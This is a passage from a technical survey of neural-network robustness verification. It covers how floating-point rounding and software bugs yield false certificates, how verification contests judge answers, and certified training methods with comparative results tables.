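In the 32-bit format, which the networks normally use, these radii are less than a thousandth of one brightness step in a single pixel. Nobody would ask for a certificate that small, so Murray ran another search at the usual ℓ2 radii of 0.3, 0.25 and 0.141, starting from real test images and allowing only whole brightness steps. It found no false certificates on the three ordinary networks. For these networks and radii, slack appeared to be enough in this search, but the certifier can't guarantee that because it doesn't analyze the rounding errors.

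A network's supplier can make those errors much larger. Murray altered the weights of the three networks so that the difference between exact and 32-bit results grew about a million times, while the exact function and the Lipschitz constant stayed almost the same. Test accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33% on the MNIST network and by less than two percentage points on the other two. The certifier approved almost as many images as before. This time, the search at the usual radii found counterexamples to 24 certificates on MNIST (0.25% of those issued), 204 on Fashion MNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%). The search can miss counterexamples, so the true numbers may be higher.

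A larger Lipschitz constant would not solve the problem, because rounding can shift a running network's output by a fixed amount between two nearly identical inputs. No finite constant therefore bounds the ratio of the output change to the input change.

### Adding the rounding error to the check

Murray keeps the Lipschitz constant L of the exact network and adds two allowances for rounding. The program certifies a region only if

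m̂(x₀) − L·ε − E₀ − E > 0,

where m̂(x₀) is the margin that the running network computes at the example. E₀ is a limit on the rounding error in that margin, and E is a limit on the rounding error at every input in the ball. The proof first uses E₀ to get from the computed margin at x₀ to the exact one. It then uses L·ε to limit how far the exact margin can fall within the ball, and E to return to the margin that the network would compute there.

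On the three-digit computer, 0.006 is a safe limit for both allowances in the small network. The computed margin at (0.597, 0) is 0.01. Subtracting 0.004 for L·ε and 0.012 for rounding leaves −0.006, so the program rejects the false certificate. At (0, 0), the certified radius falls only from 0.3 to 0.297.

For a real network, the program calculates the allowances one layer at a time:

error after the layer ≤ α × (error before the layer) + β.

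The factor α is slightly larger than the layer's spectral norm, which limits how much the layer can stretch an existing error. The term β covers new rounding error in the layer and grows with the number of products in each sum and with the size of the values. In 32-bit arithmetic, a sum of 3,072 products, one for each number in a CIFAR-10 image, can be off by about 0.02% of the total size of its terms. In 16-bit arithmetic, the same rule allows an error of more than 100%, so the program certifies nothing. The program also checks that no intermediate result can become too large for the format, because the limits on rounding would not hold if one did.

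The table shows the share of test examples that the method certifies, whether or not the network labels them correctly. HIGGS is a particle-physics dataset with 28 input values per example. The two EMNIST rows are for versions of a handwritten-character dataset with different numbers of classes. The last column uses additional measurements described below.

| Network | Exact arithmetic assumed | 32-bit rounding included | With measurements |
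|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| HIGGS | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

The correction rejected every false certificate the searches had found. On the altered networks, it certified nothing at the usual radii, a sensible result when rounding errors are that large. On most ordinary networks it removed few certificates, but on CIFAR-10 it removed more than half.

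The CIFAR-10 network's larger loss comes from the length of its inputs compared with the radius. Its size doesn't explain the loss, because the 62-class EMNIST network has the same hidden layers and lost only 1.16 percentage points. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers in the network, whereas L·ε depends on the radius. A CIFAR-10 input is about 207 times as long as its certified radius, compared with 35 times for EMNIST. On average, the rounding allowances are slightly larger than L·ε for CIFAR-10, but only 8% of it for EMNIST.

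Width has a smaller effect. On HIGGS, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons raised the loss from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points.

Much of the loss comes from assuming the worst possible rounding error in every layer. Before releasing a network, its owner can also run it in 64-bit arithmetic and measure how much the 32-bit values in the last hidden layer differ at each test image. Adding a small bound on the 64-bit run's own error to this difference gives a valid bound on the 32-bit error. The owner can also replace worst-case estimates of the intermediate values' sizes with measured sizes, plus an allowance for how much they can grow within the ball. On CIFAR-10, these changes restored about half of the lost certificates and increased the time per image from about 6 to 14 milliseconds.

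Even with these measurements, the correction loses 13 percentage points on CIFAR-10. Murray's search found no false certificates at that radius on the unaltered network, so most of the rejected certificates may well be valid. But the correction gives a guarantee that doesn't depend on the search having found every false certificate. The loss disappears if the network runs in 64-bit arithmetic, where the corrected check certified the same inputs as the check that ignores rounding.

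### Rounding losses in ERAN

Murray compared this method with ERAN, the only other publicly available verifier known to account for a network's rounding at this size. ERAN includes GPUPoly, a version of DeepPoly for graphics processors that widens its bounds to cover floating-point errors. In its standard 32-bit setting, it certified almost nothing on four of the five image networks. Murray therefore also tested a more lenient version that calculates in 64-bit arithmetic and counts only part of the 32-bit rounding. It is not fully sound for a 32-bit network, so its results are better than a sound version of the same analysis could achieve.

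The next table gives certified accuracy. The last column uses the Lipschitz method with measurements.

| Network | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, lenient 32-bit | GPUPoly, standard 32-bit | Lipschitz method, 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.09% | 96.73% | 90.46% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 49.43% | 17.49% | 0.02% | 79.08% |
| CIFAR-10 | 41.26% | 3.00% | 0.02% | 27.52% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 74.46% | 52.13% | 0.00% | 75.01% |
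| EMNIST, 47 classes | 54.54% | 0.69% | 0.00% | 70.06% |

GPUPoly tracks many products through the network and adds a rounding allowance to each. These allowances build up with the network's depth and width. The Lipschitz method carries a single error bound from layer to layer and subtracts the result from the margin at the end. On CIFAR-10, DeepPoly's more detailed analysis certifies about five percentage points more inputs than the Lipschitz method in exact arithmetic. But that analysis also has more places where rounding errors can enter, so DeepPoly certifies far fewer inputs than the Lipschitz method once rounding is taken into account.

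These networks were trained in a way that suits the Lipschitz method, so the comparison does not show how much GPUPoly would lose on other networks. It does show that a ranking of verifiers in exact arithmetic can reverse when the guarantee has to cover the network as it actually runs.

Most leading verifiers ignore rounding. Murray lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum and CORA among those that assume exact arithmetic in both the network and their own calculation. Some other tools account for floating-point execution, but only on small networks. FMIPVerify, for example, has results for MNIST images reduced to 7 × 7 pixels. Another approach translates the network into C and gives it to a general program verifier. The benchmark for that approach goes up to 170,000 weights and constants, and the verifiers solve few of its problems.

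### Programming errors

A bug can cause much larger errors than rounding, and comparing tools may not reveal them. In the 2023 verification contest, Marabou certified every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool found a counterexample. The organisers later established that a problem with an external solver had made Marabou's results unsound. The benchmark could not reveal the error because nobody knew the correct answers in advance.

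Zhou and colleagues designed SoundnessBench to provide such answers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify chosen points inside some of the input regions while resisting attacks elsewhere. They then ran PGD from 1,000 starting points with 5,000 steps each, and AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks. They kept only the 206 planted counterexamples that neither attack found. Any verifier that certifies a region containing one of these counterexamples must be wrong. The benchmark also includes regions without planted counterexamples, so a developer cannot pass the test with a verifier that certifies nothing.

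α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, both issued false certificates for networks with average pooling, a layer that replaces each small window of an image with its average. On one of these networks, both tools certified all nine false claims when they split neurons. When they split inputs, α,β-CROWN certified six and NeuralSAT three. The cause was a shared software library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that neighbouring windows never overlap. When they did overlap, it calculated wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed the bug. The case also shows why agreement between two verifiers can be weak evidence, because both may rely on the same faulty code.

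The 2023 version of Marabou certified 29 of 30 false claims on one network with a smooth activation function and two vision transformers. Its developers suspected the connection to the same external solver but did not find the exact cause. The tests exposed no errors in PyRAT or in the 2024 version of Marabou, which no longer supported vision transformers. This is only limited evidence that the other results are sound, because the verifiers left most of the planted regions undecided and errors had few opportunities to appear.

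Errors can also arise before verification begins. According to Ladner and colleagues, the contest's original format for stating claims had no precise grammar or standard program for reading it. Each team wrote its own reader, and the readers accepted slightly different forms. If a tool misreads a claim, it may correctly prove a different claim from the one intended. The 2026 contest introduced a new format with a formal grammar and shared readers.

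Another contest entrant, ACT, checks its own bounds by running the network on sample inputs. An output outside the bounds reveals a bug. Like any random test, this check can miss a faulty bound if no sample produces an output outside it.

### How the contest judges answers

The 2026 contest also changed how it checks counterexamples. In earlier years, the organisers accepted inputs within a small tolerance of the stated limits, to allow for rounding. Ladner and colleagues explain that this tolerance changes the problem. In the small network with ε = 0.59995, the smallest margin is 0.0001, so the claim is true. With a tolerance of 0.0001, a tool could submit the point (0.60005, 0), where the margin is −0.0001, as a valid counterexample. Another tool could prove the original claim, and the contest would have to accept two contradictory answers.

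Under the new rules, the submitted input must lie exactly inside the region. The organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of the software and check the output. If the output violates the claim, the counterexample counts as correct and overrides any other tool's reported proof. If the output violates the claim only when they allow an error of 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the counterexample still gets full points, but the result does not count against other tools. Using a fixed software version makes the decision repeatable, but it cannot settle every borderline case, because the reference run also rounds its results and another machine might compute a slightly different output.

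The table gives the number of incorrect results in the regular track and where they occurred. The count includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false certificates, so it is an upper limit on the number of false certificates.

| Tool | Incorrect results | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 661 on text classifiers, the rest on many benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 on text classifiers, 8 on planted counterexamples |
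| nnenum | 58 | 54 on text classifiers, 4 on other benchmarks |
| SuperSimple | 14 | Networks built from 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 on sheared digits, 3 on ACAS Xu |
| SobolBox | 2 | Image-generation networks |
| CORA | 1 | Networks built from 3-SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | Planted counterexamples |

Agate produced 84% of the incorrect results. Its developer reported that a late bug in the code that writes out counterexamples made them invalid. Reporting a real violation with an invalid counterexample wastes the user's time, but it doesn't create a false sense of safety. The other tools produced 180 incorrect results between them, none of which came from Vibecheck.

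The contest included a new version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. SuperSimple, which relies on plain PGD, found none of the planted counterexamples. α,β-CROWN found 45 and Vibecheck 39, so a more elaborate search may still find planted counterexamples that ordinary attacks miss.

On the text classifiers, a tool gained points overall only if more than 93.75% of its answers were correct. nnenum was right in 841 cases and wrong in 54 (94.0% correct), and finished with 310 points. NeuralSAT was right in 963 cases and wrong in 86 (91.8% correct), and finished with −3,270. The contest counts a negative benchmark total as zero, so further mistakes there would not have lowered NeuralSAT's overall score. NeuralSAT still came fourth overall.

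The contest also has a low threshold for crediting a proof, which people treat as a guarantee. A good guess earns as much as a real proof if nobody finds a counterexample. SobolBox samples the network and reports a proof when the range of outputs it finds contains no violation. Its developer calls these answers "high-confidence but unsound", but the contest credited it with 204 proofs. The penalty for wrong answers discourages careless guessing, but a high score does not show that a verifier is sound.

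### Proofs that another program can check

A more direct solution is for the verifier to supply its reasoning along with its answer. For the small network with ε = 0.3, it could provide these inequalities:

y₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 0.3,  y₂ ≤ (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 0.3,  x₁ ≤ 0.3.

Adding all three gives y₁ + y₂ ≤ 0.9, so the margin is at least 0.3. A separate program can confirm that each inequality is valid and add them up in exact fractions. The verifier may have found the inequalities with rounded arithmetic or faulty code, but a mistake in them would make the check fail. If the verifier used branch and bound, the checker needs such a calculation for every final case and must also confirm that the cases cover the whole region.

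The proof checker is much simpler than the search, so there is less code to trust. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs as a longer-term goal for the contest. Zhou and colleagues note that each existing proof-producing tool works only with the verifier it extends, so most other verifiers still need tests such as SoundnessBench.

Researchers can also prove that the verifier's code is correct, as Tobler and colleagues did with their certifier. Such a proof rules out programming errors only in the parts it covers. Murray's false certificates came from this certifier because its proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic, not because of a bug in its code. A checkable proof has the same limitation unless its inequalities account for rounding.

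Murray's correction closes that gap in theory, and the proof assistant Rocq has checked the mathematics. Murray developed the proof with AI tools and then reviewed its definitions, assumptions and main statements. This review matters because Rocq can check that a conclusion follows from the definitions but can't check that the definitions describe the intended network. A separate Python program issues the certificates, and it has no machine-checked proof. Murray tested it against the certifier by Tobler and colleagues, and it reproduced their results for exact arithmetic on all three image networks.

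The guarantee also depends on how the deployed system performs its arithmetic. The limits hold for any order of addition, which rules out one of the triggers that Szász and colleagues used. But they apply only to the number format the owner calculated them for, so switching a certified network from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic invalidates its certificates. They also assume that the system handles extremely small numbers in the standard way. TensorFlow, a widely used software library, replaces such numbers with zero in 32-bit calculations, so Murray ran the test networks in separate code. An extended version of the theory covers this behaviour, but Rocq has not checked the extension. The theory still does not cover operations that combine several steps into one or routines written for particular chips.

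## Training networks so that their regions can be certified

The verifiers described so far analyze a network without changing it. Certified training instead adjusts the weights until even simple bounds are close to the true values. This can remove most missed certificates, but the resulting network usually makes more mistakes on unaltered inputs.

### Minimising a bound on the worst-case loss

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a number that grows as the network's scores favour a wrong class. With two classes, the usual cross-entropy loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the correct class's score minus the other score. A network that must withstand every change in an input region should have a small loss at the worst input there. Finding that input is as hard as exact verification, so training methods use a substitute from one side or the other:

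loss at an attacked input ≤ worst-case loss ≤ loss computed from a verifier's lower bound on the margin.

Adversarial training minimises the left-hand side, and certified training minimises the right-hand side. For the small network at (0, 0) with ε = 0.4, the margin at the example is 1.2, which gives a loss of 0.26. A successful PGD attack reaches the true worst case at (0.4, 0), where the margin is 0.4 and the loss is 0.51. The interval bound on the margin is −0.4, so training with intervals (IBP) uses a loss of 0.91.

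At the start of training, interval bounds computed at the full radius ε are too loose to be useful. The original method therefore raised ε gradually over hundreds of passes through the data, while shifting the weight from the ordinary loss to the interval loss, as Kaulen and colleagues describe. Later work shortened this phase with a special choice of the network's starting weights.

### What a loose bound costs

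In the small network, no input brings both neurons to 0.8 at once, but the interval loss is as high as if one did. Training can reduce this loss by halving the two weights in the last layer. The interval bound then rises from −0.4 to 0.4, but the decision boundary on the x₁ axis moves from 0.6 to 1.2. If (1, 0) belongs to class B, the original network classifies it correctly and the new one does not. With an exact bound, the original margin would have been 0.4, and changing the weights would have reduced the loss much less.

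In real networks too, interval training makes verification more precise but lowers the network's accuracy. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) trained a small convolutional network with intervals on MNIST and CIFAR-10 at two radii each. Certified accuracy was always within 0.04 percentage points of accuracy under attack, so the verifier missed almost no robust images. But at ε = 8/255, the CIFAR-10 network classified only 34.63% of unaltered images correctly.

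### Why tighter bounds should train better networks

If loose bounds penalise behaviour that a network does not have, tighter bounds should harm training less. Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) prove a version of this in *On the Paradox of Certified Training*. On the network where interval bounds certify the most examples, a strictly tighter bound certifies all of those examples and perhaps more, so the best network for the tighter bound must be at least as good. They assume that training finds the best network.

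In practice, it does not. Jovanović and colleagues trained networks with five kinds of bound and certified each network with the bound used to train it. They measured each bound's tightness on an ordinary MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified examples against radius. hBox uses intervals for unstable neurons but tracks linear steps exactly, and DeepZ is equivalent to the earlier method that uses parallel upper and lower lines. The last two columns of the table give the share of test examples certified for the correct class.

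| Bound used in training | Tightness | Loss continuous | Sensitivity | MNIST, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | Yes | Low | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Low | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | High | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | High | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | High | 70.2% | Out of memory |

Training with intervals, the loosest bound, produced the best network on both datasets. Across six combinations of dataset and network, a tighter bound beat intervals only once, when CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% on Fashion MNIST and intervals certified 40.4%. The hBox result is the most striking because hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network.

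### Jumps and sensitivity in the loss

Jovanović and colleagues attribute the poor results to two properties that make the loss hard to minimise. The first is discontinuity. Suppose a network outputs y + 1, where y = ReLU(z), z = x + w, x lies between −1 and 1, and w is a trainable weight. For w up to 1, the true minimum output is 1, and interval bounds give this value exactly. CROWN chooses its lower line for y by comparing the two limits on z. When w is at or below zero, it uses y ≥ 0 and gets the correct bound of 1. Just above zero, it switches to y ≥ z and gets a bound of w. At w = 0.1, the bound is 0.1. Judging by the gradient there, lowering w would make the bound worse, but lowering w to zero would raise the bound to 1. In a large network, this kind of switch can occur at many neurons.

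The second property is sensitivity, which measures how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. With intervals, the bound is piecewise linear as the first layer's weights move in a fixed direction. In DeepZ and CROWN, the upper line has slope u/(u − l), where the limits l and u both depend on the weights. Each layer combines these ratios, so the bound becomes a ratio of polynomials. For a network with two hidden layers and 100 neurons in every layer, the researchers' upper estimate of the degree is 60,000. Such a function can have many local optima where gradient descent gets stuck.

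Five bounds are too few to separate the effects of these properties from those of the methods' other differences. A more controlled experiment in the same paper starts from intervals and widens them by up to 1 before each ReLU. With constant widening, the MNIST network reached 80.0%. With widening that varied in a sawtooth pattern with one jump per unit, which is never looser than constant widening, the result rose to 81.8%. With 1,000 jumps per unit, it fell to 57.0%. The extra tightness helped when there were few jumps, but the harm from many jumps outweighed that benefit.

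A version of CROWN that always uses the lower bound y ≥ z, even for neurons that are off, has no jumps, but it is much looser and trained worse networks than the original. None of the modified bounds that Jovanović and colleagues tested did better than interval bounds.

### Testing the explanation by smoothing the loss

If jumps and local optima in the loss are the cause, removing them should let tight bounds train better networks. Balauca and colleagues tested this by adding Gaussian noise to the weights and minimising the average loss over the noisy copies. The averaged loss is continuous even where the original jumps, and its local optima are shallower. Too little noise leaves the bad optima in place, and too much flattens the loss altogether.

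The first method, PGPE, estimates the direction of improvement using only the loss values of 256 noisy copies of the weights. The table gives certified accuracy for the same small network trained with different bounds, and the same complete verifier checks every result. DeepPoly computes the same bounds as CROWN.

| Dataset and ε | Intervals, ordinary | DeepPoly, ordinary | Intervals, PGPE | DeepPoly, PGPE |
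|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 91.23% | 90.04% | 87.02% | 91.53% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 77.23% | 66.69% | 74.00% | 74.28% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 37.69% | 36.72% | 34.09% | 38.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 25.72% | 22.97% | 21.75% | 22.19% |

With smoothing, DeepPoly outperforms intervals in every row, as expected from the explanation. But the reversal is partly due to intervals doing worse under PGPE, which explores only a small part of the space of possible weight changes. Smoothed DeepPoly outperforms intervals with ordinary training only at the two smaller radii. The PGPE and ordinary runs also differ in more than smoothing, since only the PGPE runs started from an adversarially trained network.

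A second method, RGS, gives a cleaner comparison. It averages the gradients at two noisy copies of the weights and otherwise keeps the settings of ordinary training. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, it raised certified accuracy with DeepPoly from 90.04% to 91.88% but lowered it with intervals from 91.23% to 90.46%.

On a deeper CIFAR-10 network with 281,000 weights, at ε = 2/255, training with intervals reached 45.36%, while training with DeepPoly reached 53.16% without smoothing and 54.91% with it. DeepPoly had most of its lead without smoothing, so looser bounds do not always train better networks. Interval errors grow with depth, which may explain why tightness mattered more here. Balauca and colleagues accept that discontinuity and sensitivity may not be the only causes of the paradox. They could not test the seven-layer network on which researchers usually compare training methods, because computing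 DeepPoly's bounds throughout training would take too long.

### Unsound bounds used only in training

The leading methods for the seven-layer network keep intervals but weaken their effect. The simplest, MTL-IBP, mixes the two substitutes for the worst-case loss:

training loss = (1 − α) × loss at the attacked input + α × loss from interval bounds.

The weight α lies between 0 and 1 and is unrelated to the slopes in α-CROWN. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) uses α = 0.5 for CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 but 0.004 at 2/255, where a very small share of interval loss is enough to make the network verifiable.

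This mixture is not an upper bound on the worst-case loss. In the small network at ε = 0.4, PGD gets stuck at a loss of 0.26 if it starts at (−0.2, 0.1), where both neurons are off. With α = 0.004, the training loss is then 0.27, about half the true worst case of 0.51.

SABR computes intervals over only a small box inside the region, placed as close as possible to the input found by an attack. If the small box has a quarter of the full radius and the attack finds (0.4, 0), the box is centred at (0.3, 0). Intervals over this box give a lower bound of 0.2 on the margin, much closer to the true minimum of 0.4 than the −0.4 from the full square. But if the attack misses the worst input, the small box may miss it too, and the bound can be too high. TAPS divides the network instead of the region, using intervals for the first layers and an attack for the rest, so that the attack's underestimate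 offsets some of the intervals' overestimate.

None of this weakens the final guarantee, because the training loss is used only to set the weights, and a sound verifier checks the finished network without using that loss. If training overlooked a counterexample, the verifier will refute the claim or return "unknown". A bad training bound can therefore reduce the number of certificates but cannot make any of them false.

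The certificates take longer to compute than those for a network trained purely with intervals, where intervals alone often suffice. De Palma's verifier first tries intervals, CROWN and a PGD attack, then runs branch and bound for up to 600 seconds per image. De Palma acknowledges that this is too slow for a system that must certify each input as it arrives.

The choice of α also has to suit the verifier. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) lowered α step by step on TinyImageNet. Accuracy on unaltered images and accuracy under attack both rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then fell sharply once the network became too hard to verify.

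### Learning from networks that cannot be certified

Adversarially trained networks are more accurate than certifiably trained ones, but verifiers can prove little about them. Two methods published in 2026 use an adversarially trained network as a teacher for a student network of the same design. De Palma's CC-Dist trains the student to reproduce the teacher's values in the layer before the final scores, and uses a mixture of attacks and intervals for both this task and classification. AD-CERT, by Melis and colleagues, trains the student to give attacked images the class probabilities that the teacher gives the unaltered ones, and adds a separate interval loss to make the student easier to verify.

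The table gives accuracy on unaltered images followed by certified accuracy, using figures collected by Melis and colleagues. SortNet is a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for ℓ∞ distances, and the others are seven-layer ReLU networks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals only | 67.49% / 55.99% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 26.77% / 19.82% |
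| SABR | 77.86% / 63.61% | 52.71% / 35.34% | 30.58% / 20.96% |
| TAPS or its small-box version | 77.05% / 64.21% | 49.96% / 35.25% | 30.63% / 22.31% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% / 64.41% | 54.28% / 35.41% | 35.97% / 27.73% |
| CC-Dist | 81.55% / 64.60% | 55.13% / 35.52% | 43.78% / 27.88% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |
| SortNet | 67.72% / 56.94% | 54.84% / 40.39% | 25.69% / 18.18% |

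At the smaller radii, the newer methods greatly improve on pure interval training in both certified accuracy and accuracy on unaltered images. At 8/255, they have raised accuracy on unaltered images by several points but certified accuracy by only about half a point.

De Palma's repeated runs show that the teacher itself helps. Over six runs on TinyImageNet, adding it raised average ordinary accuracy from 41.31% to 43.86% and average certified accuracy from 26.45% to 27.61%. Both gains were larger than chance variation would explain. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, only the gain in ordinary accuracy was clear.

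The ranking of AD-CERT above CC-Dist is much less certain. AD-CERT's lead in certified accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points, about as large as the uncertainty in De Palma's averages. Melis and colleagues also report a lead of 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, but this compares AD-CERT with their own run of CC-Dist, which certified 59.80% instead of the published 64.60%. They acknowledge that more tuning could narrow the difference.

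Tuning affects results throughout the literature. Kaulen and colleagues searched systematically for good settings of each method and compared the full range of trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. They found that many published results came from poorly tuned methods and that recent progress was smaller than it had seemed, especially at larger radii. SABR was generally better among networks with high ordinary accuracy, and MTL-IBP among those with high certified accuracy. De Palma also notes that researchers usually tune on the same images they use for evaluation. The individual certificates remain valid, but certified accuracy on new images may be somewhat lower.

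### Whether accuracy and certification must conflict

Kaulen and colleagues call ordinary and certified accuracy "inherently conflicting". A theorem described in *From Approximation to Emergence* supports the claim that accuracy can conflict with robustness even when the network is not certified. On some data distributions, a classifier can be very accurate by combining many weak clues, but every robust classifier must ignore them.

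For example, suppose one input number is 1 or −1, and its sign indicates the class correctly 90% of the time. Another 900 numbers are mostly noise, each with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.1 for class A or −0.1 for class B. The sign of their average indicates the class correctly about 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can move every number by 0.2 can shift that average from around 0.1 to around −0.1, which makes the same rule wrong about 99.9% of the time. The attack can't change the sign of the first number, but a classifier that uses only that number is limited to 90% accuracy.

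Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, reply that such examples do not resemble the problems for which people want robustness. In this example, the two classes overlap, so nearly identical inputs can have different correct labels. They propose assuming instead that natural inputs with different labels are always at least 2ε apart. The balls of radius ε around inputs of different classes then do not overlap, so a classifier can label every ball correctly and be both accurate and robust. Mangal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that standard datasets meet this condition, and accept that accuracy and robustness must conflict where the condition fails.

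They extend the argument to certification with a 2023 result by Leino. For any data separated in this way, there is a function whose margin divided by its global Lipschitz constant equals the true radius at every point. Suppose class A lies at 0 and class B at 1 on a line, with the boundary halfway. If A's margin is 0.5 − x, its Lipschitz constant is 1, and the certified radius at 0 is 0.5, the true distance to the boundary. A margin that stays at 0.5 until x = 0.45 and then drops to zero at x = 0.5 has the same boundary, but its Lipschitz constant is 10, so the certified radius at 0 is only 0.05. The two functions are equally accurate and robust, but only the first is easy to certify. Brau and colleagues use the term "signed distance classifiers" for networks designed to behave like the first function.

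Jovanović and colleagues cite a similar existence result for interval bounds, that networks certified with intervals can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. But *Interval Bound Propagation over Unbounded Contexts* (2026) also cites a later proof that interval certification has fundamental limits, so the case for Lipschitz bounds applies to intervals only with qualifications.

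Even if the ideal function exists, it may not be practical to learn. Mangal and colleagues point out that a ReLU network needs more capacity to approximate this function than to learn a boundary that is merely robust, because the margin must fall at the right rate everywhere, not just change sign in the right place. Their argument also assumes that the correct label stays the same throughout each ball. The altered CIFAR-10 images that Bartoldson and colleagues examined suggest that this is not always true at a radius of 8/255. The assumption may therefore hold when judged by the distances between photographs in a dataset but fail when judged by what people see inside the balls.

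The measured gap remains large. The table compares the AD-CERT networks with their teachers, using AutoAttack for accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and ε | Unaltered images, teacher → student | Under attack, teacher → student | Certified, student |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 88.67% → 79.21% | 72.41% → 68.39% | 65.08% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 73.55% → 53.69% | 41.99% → 36.69% | 35.84% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 46.78% → 40.06% | 33.16% → 31.14% | 28.19% |

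The students' certified accuracy is within about one to three points of their accuracy under attack, so the verifier's imprecision accounts for little of the loss. Most of the loss is in ordinary accuracy, which is 7 to 20 points below their teachers'. The verifier certified none of the first ten images for any teacher in 1,000 seconds per image. The result was less extreme for De Palma's TinyImageNet teacher, for which 17.4% of 500 images were certified, compared with 32.6% for its student.

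These figures show a conflict for particular networks and training methods, so better ones may exist. SortNet offers some evidence that they do. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, it certifies 4.5 points more than the best ReLU network in the earlier table, with slightly higher ordinary accuracy, so at least part of the gap there is due to the ReLU networks or their training. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks may have fundamental limitations at this radius. At 2/255, however, SortNet certifies about eight points less than AD-CERT and has lower ordinary accuracy, and no method in the table is best at both radii.
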